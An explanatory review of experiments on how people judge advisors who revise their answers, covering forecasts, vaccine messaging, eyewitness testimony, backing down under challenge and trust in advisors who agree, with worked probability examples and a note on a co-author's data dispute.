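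Monday's forecast still affected what students did. In the second experiment, when Tuesday's forecast was four inches, they closed the school 23% of the time if the forecast had changed and 9% if it had not. Burgeno and Joslyn interpret this as caution. But above the line, at seven inches, a change made closing slightly less common (91% compared with 95%), which caution doesn't explain. Another explanation is that students gave Monday's number a little weight. When the forecast changed to four inches, Monday's had been either two or six. A six could push many students towards closing, but a two could hardly lower a closure rate that was already 9%.

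The loss of trust also didn't accumulate much. Each service supplied forecasts for six weeks in a row, and only one of eight such runs in the first experiment showed a reliable week-to-week fall in trust in a changeable service or rise in trust in a steady one. A change apparently reduced students' trust in that week's forecasts more than their trust in the service.

People also expect changes to continue in the same direction. Burgeno and Joslyn cite research showing that when a snow forecast rises from four inches to six, people expect it to keep rising. Forecasts that use all the available information should not follow this pattern, because today's forecast would already include any rise that could be foreseen. But a forecaster who revises too slowly, in order to look consistent, does create the pattern, because each small revision leaves part of the correction for the next day.

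### Confident claims that later change

How much a change should count against an advisor depends on how sure the advisor was beforehand. Suppose that a well-calibrated advisor gives an answer a probability p of being right, and changes that probability only when new evidence arrives. Before the evidence arrives, the average of the probabilities the advisor might later give must equal p, since otherwise the advisor could already foresee being too high or too low. Let r be the chance that the advisor's probability later falls to q or lower. It cannot be more than q in those cases or more than 1 in the others, so its average is at most rq + (1 − r). That average has to equal p, which gives

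r ≤ (1 − p) / (1 − q)

A well-calibrated advisor who is 60% sure of an answer can later drop to 50% or lower up to 80% of the time. The limit is 20% for an advisor who is 90% sure and 2% for one who is 99% sure. An advisor who drops to 50% or lower on one in ten of the answers they called 99% certain was therefore overconfident, however good the new evidence was, though a single such drop can be bad luck.

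In *Negative consequences of failing to communicate uncertainties during a pandemic* (2022), Batteux, Bilovich and colleagues tested how the public reacts when a claim turns out to be wrong. In November 2020 they asked 328 British adults to imagine a government representative announcing a COVID-19 vaccine. Half read an announcement confirming that the vaccine was 60% effective, would significantly reduce infections, and would allow restrictions to end. The other half read that it was between 50% and 70% effective, that the data didn't allow a more precise figure, and that it would "hopefully" reduce infections. Everyone then read that, according to the most reliable international research, the figure was closer to 40%.

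The two groups trusted the representative equally after the announcement. After the contradiction, trust fell in both groups, but it fell further among people who had heard the certain version, ending 0.34 standard deviations below that of the other group. Their intention to be vaccinated also fell more, though the resulting gap between the groups (0.20) was not quite statistically significant.

The uncertain announcement differed from the certain one in several ways, any of which could have protected trust in the representative. Its lowest figure was ten points above the new one, while the certain figure was 20 points above it. In the uncertain version, the representative also gave a reason for the imprecision, warned that there might be things "we don't know yet", and promised less. The representative did not revise either claim, because the contradiction came from outside research. Participants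 also began with little trust in the government's handling of the pandemic (2.1 out of 5 on average), and people who trust an advisor more might have reacted differently.

Batteux and colleagues expected the uncertain version to do worse at first, but it didn't. This matches Gaertig and Simmons's finding that people don't rate advisors lower for giving a range. An earlier vaccine experiment that Batteux and colleagues discuss did find an initial loss of trust, but its announcement used wording such as "we are not sure exactly how effective it will be". That wording is close to the first-person doubt that lowered ratings in Gaertig and Simmons's studies.

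Evidence from other fields is less consistent. Batteux and colleagues describe research in which people blamed intelligence forecasters less for a terrorist attack if the forecasters had communicated uncertainty. Investors likewise found financial forecasters less trustworthy when a wrong forecast had not mentioned uncertainty, although they kept their money in the investment. Researchers studying geological forecasts, however, found no evidence that forecasters who had expressed certainty lost more credibility after an unlikely event than those who had expressed uncertainty.

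*The impact of nontransparent health communication during the COVID-19 pandemic* reports a survey of 763 people who were hesitant about COVID-19 vaccines. Almost 35% said that communication from scientists and politicians had made them more sceptical of vaccines in general. Of these, about 61% said that key information had been missing, including information about uncertainty, and about 91% blamed communication they couldn't understand. These are people's own accounts of why they became sceptical, and they may have had other reasons.

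Jurors seem to be more forgiving of a witness whose story changes if the witness is confident. In *Effects of testimonial inconsistencies and eyewitness confidence on mock-juror judgments* (2002), Brewer and Burke had 130 mock jurors listen to an audio-taped trial for armed robbery. They varied the main prosecution evidence, a witness's answers to questions from both sides, so that the answers were either consistent or inconsistent and either confident or less so. The jurors then judged how likely the defendant was to have committed the crime and gave a verdict. The witness's confidence strongly affected these judgments, whether or not the testimony was consistent. Consistency had only a weak effect, which was not statistically significant.

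This is surprising because, according to *Effects of Inconsistent Eyewitness Statements on Mock-Jurors' Evaluations of the Eyewitness* (1995), lawyers commonly point out inconsistencies in cross-examination and invite jurors to conclude that the witness's memory is faulty. Brewer and Burke had about 32 jurors in each of their four groups, so they could easily have missed a modest effect. The kind of inconsistency may also matter. *Effects of Inconsistencies in Eyewitness Testimony on Mock-Juror Decision Making* (1996) distinguishes witnesses who add something new in court from those who contradict an earlier statement or contradict themselves on the stand.

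Brewer and Burke suggest that confidence dominates when testimony covers many issues, and matters less when testimony is brief and concerns only one. A juror hears confidence in every answer, but has to remember an earlier answer to notice an inconsistency. In the vaccine experiment, people had one number to remember, and the contradiction was directly about that number. An advisor may keep the benefit of sounding sure if a change of answer is easy to miss in a long conversation.

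### When changing one's mind persuades

Under some conditions, changing opinion makes an advisor more persuasive. Reich's Stanford dissertation, *The upside of evaluative inconsistency* (2014), reports experiments in which people found a source who had changed opinion more persuasive than one who gave a single message or consistent messages over time. Reich calls this the contradiction effect. It appeared with medical decisions, university policies and real consumer choices.

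Reich's explanation is that people are surprised when an advisor switches sides, so they look for a reason. If the advisor offers strong arguments for the new position, people infer that the advisor has considered more information and thought harder about the topic, and they give the new opinion more weight. Participants' ratings of how much the advisor had learned and thought statistically accounted for the effect. This supports the explanation but doesn't prove it, because people may think better of an advisor because the advisor persuaded them.

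The effect appeared only when strong arguments supported the change, both opinions came from the same source, and people trusted that source. Otherwise it disappeared or reversed. The same-source condition supports Reich's account, because if hearing both sides were enough to make the second more convincing, the effect would also have appeared when the opinions came from two different people.

Tormala and his colleague Derek Rucker apply the idea to politics in Scientific American's *The Upside of Uncertainty*. Voters who trust a candidate are likely to assume that a change of position reflects new information, while those who don't will see flip-flopping or pandering. Maglio (2021), in *New Research Explains Why Confessions Are Convincing*, tells teachers more simply that changing your mind and admitting a mistake makes you more credible. Reich's results don't support a rule that broad,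 since the advantage depended on good arguments and existing trust.

Karmarkar and Tormala also used surprise to explain the hesitant expert's advantage, which Løhre and colleagues failed to replicate. That failure makes surprise a less secure explanation for the contradiction effect, but it doesn't refute the effect itself, which concerns a change of opinion rather than hesitation.

### The apparent cause, earlier trust and the outcome

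Surprise can also count against an advisor. In *How Do Retail Investors Evaluate the Credibility of Directionally Inconsistent Analyst Revisions?*, Potsaid, Rupar and Venkataraman began from the same theory as Reich and predicted a loss of credibility. The 382 participants included in their analysis had experience trading stocks. They judged a fictional analyst who had recommended holding a company's stock and forecast its earnings, then revised both at once. For some participants, the two revisions agreed, for example when he raised his earnings forecast and upgraded the stock to a buy. For others, they pointed in opposite directions, for example when he cut the forecast but upgraded the stock.

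Participants rated the analyst's competence and trustworthiness from 1 to 5. His credibility, the average of the two, was 3.50 when his revisions agreed with each other and 3.17 when they conflicted. Participants were also less inclined to say they could rely on his report when the revisions conflicted. Everyone saw an analyst who had changed his mind, so the experiment didn't test whether he would have been trusted more if he had kept his original view.

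In a separate test with 117 people, conflicting revisions were clearly more surprising than matching ones. Reich's sources and this analyst therefore both surprised people, but the analyst gave no reasons. There can be good reasons for conflicting revisions, such as a stock price that has fallen much further than the weaker earnings justify, which would make the stock a better buy. But investors often don't hear them. Potsaid and colleagues examined 20 real reports with conflicting revisions, and only four addressed the conflict. Snow forecasts need less explaining, because anyone can guess that Tuesday's forecaster knows more than Monday's did.

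Earlier trust seems to work differently in the two sets of experiments. Reich found that a change of advice could backfire when people distrusted the source. Potsaid and colleagues told participants whether the analyst's firm had financial ties to the company. Conflicting revisions made an analyst without ties seem significantly less trustworthy, but not an analyst with ties, whom participants already trusted much less. The difference between the two analysts was clearest when the new recommendation was to buy, which is what a company would want from an analyst with ties to it.

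These findings are compatible if trust affects both how people explain a revision and how much trust the advisor has left to lose. When asked why the analyst had revised his views, 63% of participants put his beliefs about the company first if he had no ties, compared with 33% if he had ties. An odd revision therefore reflected on the analyst himself if he had no ties, but participants could blame it on his firm's interests or on private information if he had them. Conflicting revisions damaged his reputation for competence about equally in both cases.

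The third influence is whether the new advice turns out to be right. Burgeno and Joslyn's final experiment allows a direct comparison, because one of the two forecasts was correct whenever they differed.

| Monday's forecast | Tuesday's forecast | Average trust after the outcome |
|---|---|---|
| Right | Unchanged | 3.70 |
| Wrong | Changed to the right number | 3.21 |
| Wrong | Unchanged | 3.11 |
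| Right | Changed to a wrong number | 2.89 |

Students trusted a forecast that changed from wrong to right about half a point less than one that had been right throughout, and only 0.10 points more than one that stayed wrong. The 0.10 difference was not statistically significant. In the first two experiments, the advantage over staying wrong was larger, at 0.29 and 0.19 points, and statistically significant. Burgeno and Joslyn conclude that forecasters who care about trust should update when they believe they have better information.

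That advice compares a change that proves right with a refusal to change that proves wrong, but forecasters must decide before they know the outcome. Suppose that one of the two numbers will be right, and that the probability of it being the new one is s. Using the averages in the table, expected trust is 3.21s + 2.89(1 − s) if the forecaster changes the number and 3.11s + 3.70(1 − s) if not. Changing leads to more trust only when s is above about 0.89. This threshold is rough, because it depends on differences of a few tenths of a point among 158 students. But a school is better off with the new number whenever s is above 0.5, so a forecaster who thought only of trust would sometimes withhold the better forecast.

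## Backing down when challenged: what people conclude about the advisor

When an advisor changes an answer after an objection, people also see how the advisor handles disagreement, which they don't see when a forecaster revises a forecast overnight. They may conclude that the advisor is sensible enough to accept a correction, or that the advisor gives in too easily. Researchers have found both reactions, and which one people have seems to depend on how the objector supports the objection. However, most of the evidence comes from onlookers, so it may not apply to people who challenge their own advisor.

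### Giving way on a matter of taste

In *Attributional bias and the easily persuaded other* (Cialdini, Braver and Lewis, 1974), observers watched a persuader try to change another person's mind. They thought people who resisted were more intelligent than people who gave way, according to *The Self-presentational Consequences of Upholding One's Stance in Spite of the Evidence* (John, Jeong and colleagues, 2019). The issue was a matter of taste with no correct answer, so observers could not have been rewarding anyone for being right. John and colleagues suggest that observers saw the exchange as a contest of intelligence, which the persuader won if the other person gave way.

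A user who tells an AI assistant that it is wrong is in the persuader's position, but John and colleagues report only what the observers thought. If persuaders also see the exchange as a contest, they should think less of the person who lost it. But persuaders usually believe what they are arguing for, so they may think that someone who comes round to their view has recognised a good argument.

### Giving way to evidence

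John and colleagues expected observers to react differently when a question has a correct answer and the challenge consists of facts. Backing down should make someone look intelligent, because intelligent people respond to good evidence. It should also make them look less confident, because people who are sure of an opinion are less likely to change it, and observers may assume that someone who hasn't changed their mind is sure.

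In one experiment, 311 people recruited online imagined that they were investors at a competition where entrepreneurs pitch business ideas. They read that a moderator, himself a successful entrepreneur, had found that one contestant's plan left out labour costs, so profits would be 5% lower than projected. Half read that the contestant corrected his projection, and half read that he insisted it was right. Participants then rated from 1 to 7 how far they agreed that the contestant should advance to the next round. The average rating was 4.95 if he had backed down and 3.45 if he had not.

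The researchers also used a real dispute from Chile, where an electricity company offered indigenous families money to leave land where it wanted to build a power plant. Participants read about someone who gave an opinion on why the families kept refusing and then saw an interview or video that contradicted it. In one version, this person was a candidate for a job as a judge or politician. The table shows the average ratings of intelligence and confidence, again from 1 to 7.

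| Person rated | Intelligence, backed down | Intelligence, held firm | Confidence, backed down | Confidence, held firm |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Entrepreneur with a costing error | 5.13 | 3.97 | 4.50 | 5.65 |
| Person with an opinion on the families | 5.10 | 3.74 | 4.61 | 5.54 |
| Candidate for judge | 4.46 | 3.36 | 4.07 | 5.51 |
| Candidate for politician | 4.66 | 3.07 | 4.33 | 5.41 |

Participants rated people who refused to back down as confident but unintelligent, as the paper's abstract states. One sentence in the overview of the studies and another in the general discussion mistakenly describe them as intelligent but lacking confidence.

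Contrary to the confidence heuristic, participants rated the entrepreneur as more confident but less intelligent when he held firm, presumably because they had just read that he was wrong. The two ratings would probably be closer if participants didn't know whether his figures were right.

John and colleagues tested whether the ratings of intelligence explained the decision about who should advance. Backing down raised support for the entrepreneur by 1.50 points. Statistically, his higher perceived intelligence accounted for a gain of 0.87 and his lower perceived confidence for a loss of 0.20, which leaves 0.83 unexplained. Some of the remainder may come from the business plan, which is better once he has corrected his projection. An investor could prefer the corrected plan without thinking any better of him.

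How much it matters to seem less confident depends on the job. In another experiment, 186 people read about two participants in a debate. After a moderator presented facts that contradicted both, one changed position and the other didn't. When the job was engineer, 72.9% thought the one who changed position was better suited to it, but when it was motivational speaker, only 48.9% did. The nearly even split for motivational speaker means that holding firm didn't hurt, but it isn't evidence that it helped.

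A larger experiment, with 807 people, compared the candidates for judge and politician. Participants rated the would-be judge's suitability at 4.38 if he had backed down and 2.87 if he had not. Backing down also helped the politician, but by less (4.18 compared with 3.33). That it helped him at all is a little surprising, since people often deride politicians as flip-floppers, and John and colleagues mention the argument that John Kerry lost the 2004 American presidential election because he changed his position on the Iraq War. But voters usually hear several explanations for a candidate's change of position, whereas these participants watched the video that contradicted the candidate, and 93% of people in a separate test agreed that the video was good evidence.

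### Investors who challenge and then judge

In all of these experiments, one person raised the objection and another judged the response. John and colleagues also studied a real pitch competition in the United States, where the investors asking the questions also helped decide who advanced. This is their closest evidence on how people react when someone backs down in response to their objection.

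In the semi-final, 84 entrepreneurs, chosen from 368 applicants, gave short pitches to a panel of venture capitalists. The panel then questioned each for two minutes and sometimes presented facts that contradicted what they had said. Coders who did not know the purpose of the study read the transcripts and judged that 20 of the 84 had backed down. The panel sent 22 entrepreneurs to the final, and the odds of advancing were 5.87 times as high for those who had backed down as for the rest.

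The paper describes entrepreneurs who backed down as 5.87 times more likely to advance, but that figure is an odds ratio, which is larger than the ratio of probabilities when the outcome is fairly common. The published totals and the odds ratio fit only one split, in which 11 of the 20 who backed down advanced (55%) and so did 11 of the other 64 (17%). Those who backed down were therefore about three times as likely to advance. Because the sample is small, the true odds ratio could plausibly be anywhere from about 2 to 18.

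The researchers did not control who backed down, so something else may explain the difference. Entrepreneurs who know their market well may find it easier to adapt a plan and to impress a panel. The panel may also have asked different questions of entrepreneurs it already liked. And because the investors only sometimes presented contradictory facts, the 64 who held firm may include some who were never presented with any.

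The coders' examples also suggest that many of the challenges were closer to advice than to proof of an error. One entrepreneur sold goods through Amazon, and when an investor asked why he didn't also sell through his own site, he agreed to do so. Another sold skincare products to males aged 12 and over. When an investor recommended a narrower age range, the entrepreneur called this "a great point" and said they should probably leave teenagers out. Investors may reward entrepreneurs who take advice because they are easier to work with, or investors may just enjoy having their advice taken. Either motive could lead an objector to favour someone who gives way, even when the objection is mistaken.

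### A research study or another person's vote

To compare their findings with those of Cialdini, Braver and Lewis, John and colleagues ran an experiment with 645 people. Participants evaluated someone who had answered yes or no when asked whether capital punishment deters crime, and who was then contradicted. In the factual version, the person was asked for a view based on the available evidence and was contradicted by a study comparing murder rates. In the opinion version, the person was asked for a personal opinion and was contradicted by another participant's answer in a poll.

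The effect of backing down reversed between the versions. The table shows the average ratings of the person's judgment, intelligence and likability.

| Rating | Factual version, backed down | Factual version, held firm | Opinion version, backed down | Opinion version, held firm |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Good judgment | 4.72 | 3.81 | 3.74 | 4.60 |
| Intelligence | 4.29 | 3.93 | 3.65 | 4.53 |
| Likability | 4.32 | 4.01 | 4.03 | 4.40 |

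People who yielded to another person's answer lost 0.88 points in perceived intelligence, while those who yielded to a study gained 0.36. John and colleagues cite Cialdini, Braver and Lewis as evidence that resisting persuasion affects how competent someone seems but not how warm. But in this experiment, raters also liked the person less for giving way to a bare opinion. Confidence was the only rating that moved in the same direction in both versions. Across the two, it averaged 3.17 for those who backed down and 5.65 for those who held firm, by far the largest difference in the experiment.

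John and colleagues attribute the reversal to the difference between factual issues and matters of opinion. But the challenger also offered data in one version and only disagreement in the other, so the experiment can't separate the two explanations. Whether capital punishment deters crime is a factual question even when someone asks for a personal opinion on it, so participants may have thought less of the person mainly for giving in without a reason to change.

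To separate the explanations, researchers would need to vary the two features independently. They could have one person give up a factual answer because a stranger disagreed, and another give up a personal opinion after reading relevant data. If evidence is what matters, observers should think less of the first person and better of the second.

Observers also gave people credit for yielding to evidence whether or not it led them to the truth. Some of the people they evaluated had said that capital punishment deters crime and others had said that it doesn't, and each then saw a study that contradicted their answer. Only one of those answers can be right, so some of the people who backed down must have abandoned a correct answer. Even so, the effect of backing down did not depend on the starting answer. The interviews about the Chilean families were also chosen to contradict whatever the person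 had first said, and again the starting answer made no difference. Observers therefore seem to reward a reasonable response to the evidence a person is given, much as they forgave a witness who was wrong for a good reason.

### Embarrassment and the decision to hold firm

People seem to expect these reactions. John and colleagues asked 198 people to take a position on the Chilean dispute, showed them an interview that contradicted it, and had them imagine either changing their mind or not. Participants predicted that an observer would rate their intelligence at 4.63 if they changed their mind and 3.98 if they didn't, and their confidence at 3.75 if they changed their mind and 4.85 if they didn't. They were right about the direction of both effects but underestimated the effect on intelligence ratings, predicting a gain of 0.65 points when observers of the same dispute rated people who backed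 down 1.36 points higher.

In a final experiment, 816 people decided whether to change their answer, knowing that other people's ratings of them would determine a small bonus. The bonus depended on how confident they seemed for some, and on how good their judgment seemed for others, but this made no detectable difference to how many backed down. The number of observers seemed to matter more, since 56.3% backed down when one person would see their decision and 50.6% when 20 would. John and colleagues conclude that people hold firm to avoid embarrassment, even when doing so works against them.

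The evidence for that conclusion is weaker than the paper suggests. If the groups were about equal in size, a gap of 5.7 percentage points would arise by chance roughly one time in ten. The paper reports a statistically significant effect of privacy, but its regression coefficients imply the effect came almost entirely from one of the two bonus groups.

If backing down is embarrassing, though, observers have a reason to respect it, because someone who changes an answer despite the embarrassment probably found the evidence hard to dismiss. Observers in the experiment with the judge and the politician did think that candidates who backed down were more embarrassed than those who held firm. When an advisor gives way to everyone without discomfort, backing down is not a sign of strong evidence, but an observer who sees only one exchange may not be able to tell which kind of advisor they are watching.

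John and colleagues suggest that people who change their minds might still appear confident if they announce the change assertively or describe it as an evolution in their thinking, but they did not test this. They ran all their studies in the United States, and they suggest that people in cultures that put more weight on group harmony may save face by publicly revising a position instead of repeating it.

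### The dispute over a co-author's data

Francesca Gino, who co-wrote the 2019 paper on backing down, has faced allegations of data fabrication in other work, which she denies. In 2023 Harvard asked for the retraction of four of her co-authored articles because of concerns about data tampering, according to Many Co-Authors, a project by six of her collaborators that records who collected the data for her papers. Harvard revoked her tenure in 2025. In November 2026 a judge ruled for the university on all eight claims in her lawsuit, but did not decide whether she had committed misconduct (Chavez, 2026, *Federal Judge Dismisses Former HBS Professor Francesca Gino's Claims, Averting Trial*). She has since asked him to reconsider one claim (Chavez and Devine Guzmán, 2026, *Former HBS Professor Francesca Gino Asks Court to Reconsider Ruling in Harvard Lawsuit*). The papers at issue in the case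 date from 2012, 2014, 2015 and 2020, so the 2019 paper is not one of them.

Many Co-Authors lists three studies for the 2019 paper, which reports five, so the entry may not cover everything in it. All three of Gino's co-authors responded, and the project's table records no study in which she was involved in collecting the data. The project posted the co-authors' answers about who collected the data without checking them, and where they said Gino had played no part, it did not ask about the data themselves. The paper links to its data, so other researchers can reanalyse them, but a replication by a separate team would be more reassuring.

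### When the judge cannot tell who is right

The entrepreneur who left out labour costs had clearly made a mistake, and the participants knew it. John and colleagues did not test how people judge an advisor who abandons a correct answer to a simple factual question, such as whether Rome is north of New York, when someone objects without giving a reason. In such cases, the person judging the advisor often doesn't know the answer.

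If observers reward people for responding to evidence, their judgment of the advisor should depend on whether the objection looks like evidence. The advisor should seem intelligent for giving way to a false but plausible statistic, but not for giving way to "I don't think so." If observers see a contest, as in the explanation for Cialdini, Braver and Lewis's result, the advisor should seem less intelligent in both cases because the other person won. A false statistic would therefore be a good test of the two accounts. Falk and Zimmermann's model of consistency also predicts that the advisor will seem less intelligent if people treat any change of answer as a sign of weakness. All three accounts are compatible with the advisor seeming less confident, which John and colleagues found in every experiment that measured it.

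The objector is likely to see the same exchange differently from an onlooker, even if both reason well. Suppose that able advisors change their answer after 90% of correct objections and 10% of mistaken ones, and that weak advisors change theirs after half of each. For simplicity, ignore the fact that able advisors make fewer errors in the first place, which would count somewhat against anyone who backs down. If a judge believes that the objection is correct with probability v, the chance that an advisor gives way is:

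- for an able advisor: 0.9v + 0.1(1 − v) = 0.1 + 0.8v
- for a weak advisor: 0.5

Backing down should make an advisor seem more able to people who think the objection is probably right, and less able to those who think it is probably wrong. It should make no difference to someone who thinks the odds are even. If half of all advisors are able, an objector who is 80% sure of being right should raise their estimate that the advisor is able from 50% to about 60% after the advisor backs down. An onlooker who thinks the objection has a 30% chance of being right should lower theirs to about 40%.

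Objectors also tend to overrate their own answers. An objector who is wrong half the time but feels 80% sure will take an advisor's backing down as a sign of competence, even though it is no evidence of competence. This happens even when the objector says only "I don't think so", because the objector knows the reasons behind the objection and an onlooker doesn't. If the objector later learns that the advisor's first answer was right, they should lower their estimate of the chance that the advisor is competent to about 17%, but an objector who never checks will keep the better impression.

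## When the advisor yields to the person being advised

People who think better of an advisor for yielding to their objection will not necessarily give more weight to the advisor's next answer. They might do so out of reciprocity of influence, the tendency to take more advice from someone who has taken one's own. They might also, without feeling any obligation, treat the advisor's agreement as a sign of accuracy. Researchers have studied both tendencies, but mostly with advisors who yielded without hearing an objection or who agreed from the start.

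### Partners who gave ground

*Reciprocity of social influence* (Mahmoodi, Bahrami and Mehring, 2018) tested whether people listen more to a partner who listens to them. On each trial, a participant watched 91 dots flash one after another in about a second and a half, marked where the first one had appeared, and rated their confidence. The participant then saw where a partner had placed the same dot. On some trials the participant could revise their answer, and on others they watched the partner revise. A revised answer had to lie between the two first answers. The researchers measured influence the same way as the weight of advice.

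A computer program simulated every partner. It drew their first answers from the same distribution around the correct position, with errors based on those of people in a pilot study, so all were equally accurate. The partners differed only in how they revised their answers.

In the first experiment, 20 students in Freiburg believed they were working with three people in other rooms. A yielding partner moved 55% of the way towards the student's answer on average, and a stubborn one moved 30%. The third partner never revised, because only the student made revisions when working with that partner. The 17 students in the analysis gave more weight to the yielding partner than to either of the others. They gave the stubborn partner about as much weight as the third, which suggests that yielding increased a partner's influence but stubbornness did not clearly reduce it. The stubborn partner was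 only slightly more stubborn than the students themselves, who moved 36% of the way on average.

On a scale of 1 to 10, the students liked the yielding partner more than the stubborn one (7.64 compared with 5.94), but no more than the partner who never revised (7.52). They did not rate the yielding partner's performance higher, but the researchers had told them to judge performance only by the partners' first answers. So the students followed the yielding partner more without thinking that partner's first answers were better.

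In a second experiment, 30 students each worked with one partner, who was yielding in one phase and stubborn in the other. The partner moved 50% of the way toward the student's answer in the yielding phase and 7% in the stubborn phase. Students gave the partner's advice a weight of about 0.37 in the yielding phase and 0.31 in the stubborn phase, whichever came first. This difference of about 0.06 was statistically reliable but small, at about 15% of the difference in the partner's movement.

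The yielding partner moved about halfway toward the student's answer, which is the best response to an equally accurate person. Mahmoodi and colleagues therefore compared a partner who took the student's answer seriously with one who largely ignored it. An advisor who capitulates abandons their own answer completely, and people may react differently to that.

### Computers that gave ground

Another 30 students did the same task as in the second experiment, but the researchers told them that their partner was a computer. Most of them gave more weight to the computer when it was stubborn than when it yielded, although the difference was not statistically significant. They relied on the computer more overall, giving it an average weight of 0.42, compared with 0.34 for the supposed human.

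Mahmoodi and colleagues attribute the difference to a social norm. To keep their influence, people may reward a partner who takes their advice. They may ignore a partner who doesn't, either as punishment or to avoid seeming inferior. These motives make little sense with a computer, which nobody expects to follow the norm.

The students' ratings of themselves help to rule out a wish to be accurate as the explanation for their behaviour. With both kinds of partner, students rated their own performance lower after the stubborn phase than after the yielding one, while their ratings of the partner barely changed (6.81 and 6.63). Being ignored apparently made them doubt themselves. If they wanted to be accurate, they should then have relied on the partner more. Most students leaned that way with the stubborn computer, but they did the opposite with the supposed human.

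Mahmoodi, Nili and colleagues, in *Distinct neurocomputational mechanisms support informational and socially normative conformity* (2022), repeated the comparison with 60 people. Participants came to the laboratory in groups of three and met briefly. Each then did four blocks of the dot task, two with partners they believed were the other participants and two with partners they believed were computers. All four partners were again simulated, and one of each kind yielded while the other did not. Participants received no feedback.

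Participants moved further towards a human partner's answer if that partner had moved further towards theirs on the previous trial. When the partner was a computer, its previous revision had no detectable effect, and the difference between human and computer partners was statistically significant. This is stronger evidence than the 2018 comparison because the same people reciprocated with humans but not with computers. However, overlapping teams ran both studies using nearly the same task, so a test by other researchers with ordinary questions would add more than another study using dots.

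In the later experiment, yielding had the largest effect when participants were unsure of their answer to the current question, and only a small effect when they were confident. Only the partner's latest revision had a detectable effect. Even so, the gap between the two human partners widened during a block, as participants moved further towards the yielding partner and less far towards the stubborn one. An advisor who yields might therefore gain influence mainly on the next question, and only if the other person is unsure of the answer.

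### Agreement as a substitute for feedback

People who never learn the right answers still have a clue to an advisor's accuracy, which is how often the advisor agrees with them. Suppose that a question has two possible answers, that the judge is right with probability a and the advisor with probability b, and that they decide independently. They agree when both are right or both are wrong, so

probability of agreement = ab + (1 − a)(1 − b)

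A judge who is right 70% of the time will agree on 62% of questions with an advisor who is right 80% of the time, and on 54% with one who is right 60% of the time. Given enough questions, the judge can tell which advisor is better without any feedback. If the judge is only guessing, every advisor will agree with them half the time, so the judge can't use agreement to compare advisors.

In *The role of decision confidence in advice-taking and trust formation*, Pescetelli and Yeung (2019) proposed that people also take their own confidence into account when they judge an advisor. If a judge is 80% sure of an answer and the advisor disagrees, the judge should think there is a 20% chance that the advisor is right. If the judge is only 55% sure, that chance is 45%, so the disagreement is hardly any evidence against the advisor. On this account, advisors gain the most trust when they agree with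 answers people are confident in.

Pescetelli and Yeung tested this in three experiments. Participants judged which of two briefly shown boxes contained more dots, heard a recorded opinion from one of several advisors, and then gave a final answer with a new confidence rating. The researchers adjusted the difficulty so that participants were right about 71% of the time before hearing the advice. Roughly half the participants heard a tone whenever their final answer was wrong, and the rest received no feedback on individual answers. The researchers measured how much participants said they trusted each advisor and how far the advice moved their confidence.

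In the first experiment, with 46 participants, the advisors' answers were independent of the participants' answers. Participants trusted accurate advisors more than inaccurate ones, and well-calibrated advisors more than those whose confidence was unrelated to their accuracy. The advisors they trusted more also influenced them more. The researchers found no significant difference between participants with and without feedback, so agreement seems to have been a fairly good substitute for feedback.

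The second experiment, with another 46 participants, separated agreement from accuracy. The table shows how often the researchers intended each advisor to agree with the participant's first answer.

| Advisor | Right overall | Agreed overall | Agreed when participant was right | Agreed when participant was wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Accurate and agreeing | 80% | 80% | 93% | 50% |
| Accurate and disagreeing | 80% | 60% | 79% | 17% |
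| Inaccurate and agreeing | 60% | 80% | 79% | 83% |
| Inaccurate and disagreeing | 60% | 60% | 64% | 50% |

The inaccurate and agreeing advisor agreed slightly more often when the participant was wrong, so a participant who knew this should have become a little less confident whenever this advisor agreed. But without feedback, participants' trust ratings depended on how often an advisor agreed with them, and the advisor's accuracy had no detectable effect. Agreement also had the larger effect on how much the advice influenced participants, but accurate advisors had slightly more influence than inaccurate ones, a difference at the edge of statistical significance.

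Feedback made accuracy matter more to the trust ratings. But when advisors were equally accurate, participants with feedback still placed more trust in those who agreed with them more often, and were more influenced by them. Pescetelli and Yeung suggest this is due to confirmation bias, in which people give more weight to evidence that supports what they already think.

In the third experiment, all the advisors were equally accurate and agreed with participants equally often overall, but they differed in when they agreed. Without feedback, participants gave their highest trust ratings to the advisor who agreed mainly when the participant was confident. They trusted this advisor significantly more than one whose agreement was unrelated to the participant's confidence, but not significantly more than one who agreed mainly when the participant was unsure. With feedback, the advisor who agreed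 mainly when the participant was unsure received the highest ratings, and the one who agreed mainly when the participant was confident received the lowest. That makes sense, because support is most useful to someone who has the right answer but might abandon it.

Pescetelli and Yeung also simulated many people judging one another in this way, split into two groups that were equally accurate but leaned towards different answers. When feedback was rare and the evidence was weak, members of each group came to trust their own group more. This happened because each member used their own answers to check everyone else's, even though no one in the model preferred agreement for its own sake.

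All of these advisors gave one answer per question. An advisor who yields gives two, and the effect on trust should depend on which one the judge counts. Suppose a judge is 80% sure of an answer, the advisor disagrees, and the advisor then adopts the judge's answer. From the judge's point of view, the advisor's first answer had a 20% chance of being right and the second has an 80% chance. A judge who counts the second answer will think the advisor more accurate, even though the advisor only copied the judge's answer.

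The judge could notice the mistake by considering how often a good advisor would agree with them. Someone who is right 70% of the time should agree with even a perfect advisor on only 70% of questions. An advisor who ends up agreeing every time must therefore share all of the judge's errors. But people who overrate their own accuracy expect a good advisor to agree with them more often, so a judge who believes they are nearly always right would not suspect an advisor who always ends up agreeing.

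### Choosing the advisor who agrees

Trusting an agreeing advisor has larger consequences if people seek that advisor out. Jaquiery tested this with a similar dot task in *Psychology of advisor choice*. Participants worked with two advisors for 30 trials each, then chose between them on another 60 trials. They did this twice, with a new pair each time, and received no feedback while learning about the advisors.

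In one experiment, one advisor was right 80% of the time and the other 60%. The 50 people in the analysis chose the more accurate advisor 57% of the time. In another experiment, both advisors were right 71% of the time, but one agreed with the participant on 77% of trials and the other on 52%. The 50 people in that analysis chose the advisor who agreed more often 61% of the time. Many participants in both experiments chose the two advisors about equally often, but nearly all of those with a preference favoured the more accurate advisor in the first experiment and the one who agreed more often in the second.

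These preferences were modest. In both experiments, participants chose the advisor at the top of the screen about two thirds of the time, a stronger preference than the ones for accuracy or agreement. The researchers varied the advisors' positions, so this habit doesn't explain the results, but it suggests that many participants were not thinking hard about whom to ask.

Jaquiery also compared accurate and inaccurate advisors in a history quiz, in which 62 participants judged whether events had happened before or after a given year. Participants who received feedback while learning about the advisors later chose the more accurate one 67% of the time, compared with 45% for those without feedback, which was not distinguishable from chance. The more accurate advisor was always at the top of the screen, so position may have contributed to the 67%, but participants without feedback saw the same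 layout and showed no such preference.

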